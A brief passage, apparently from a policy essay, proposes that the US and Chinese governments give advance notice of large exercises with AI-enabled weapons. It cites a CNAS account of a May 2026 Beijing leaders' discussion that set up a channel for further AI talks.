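The two governments could also tell each other about large exercises with AI-enabled weapons in advance, without revealing their indicator lists. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which could carry these notices. Advance notice would make routine exercises less alarming, and an unannounced one would become a more informative sign.
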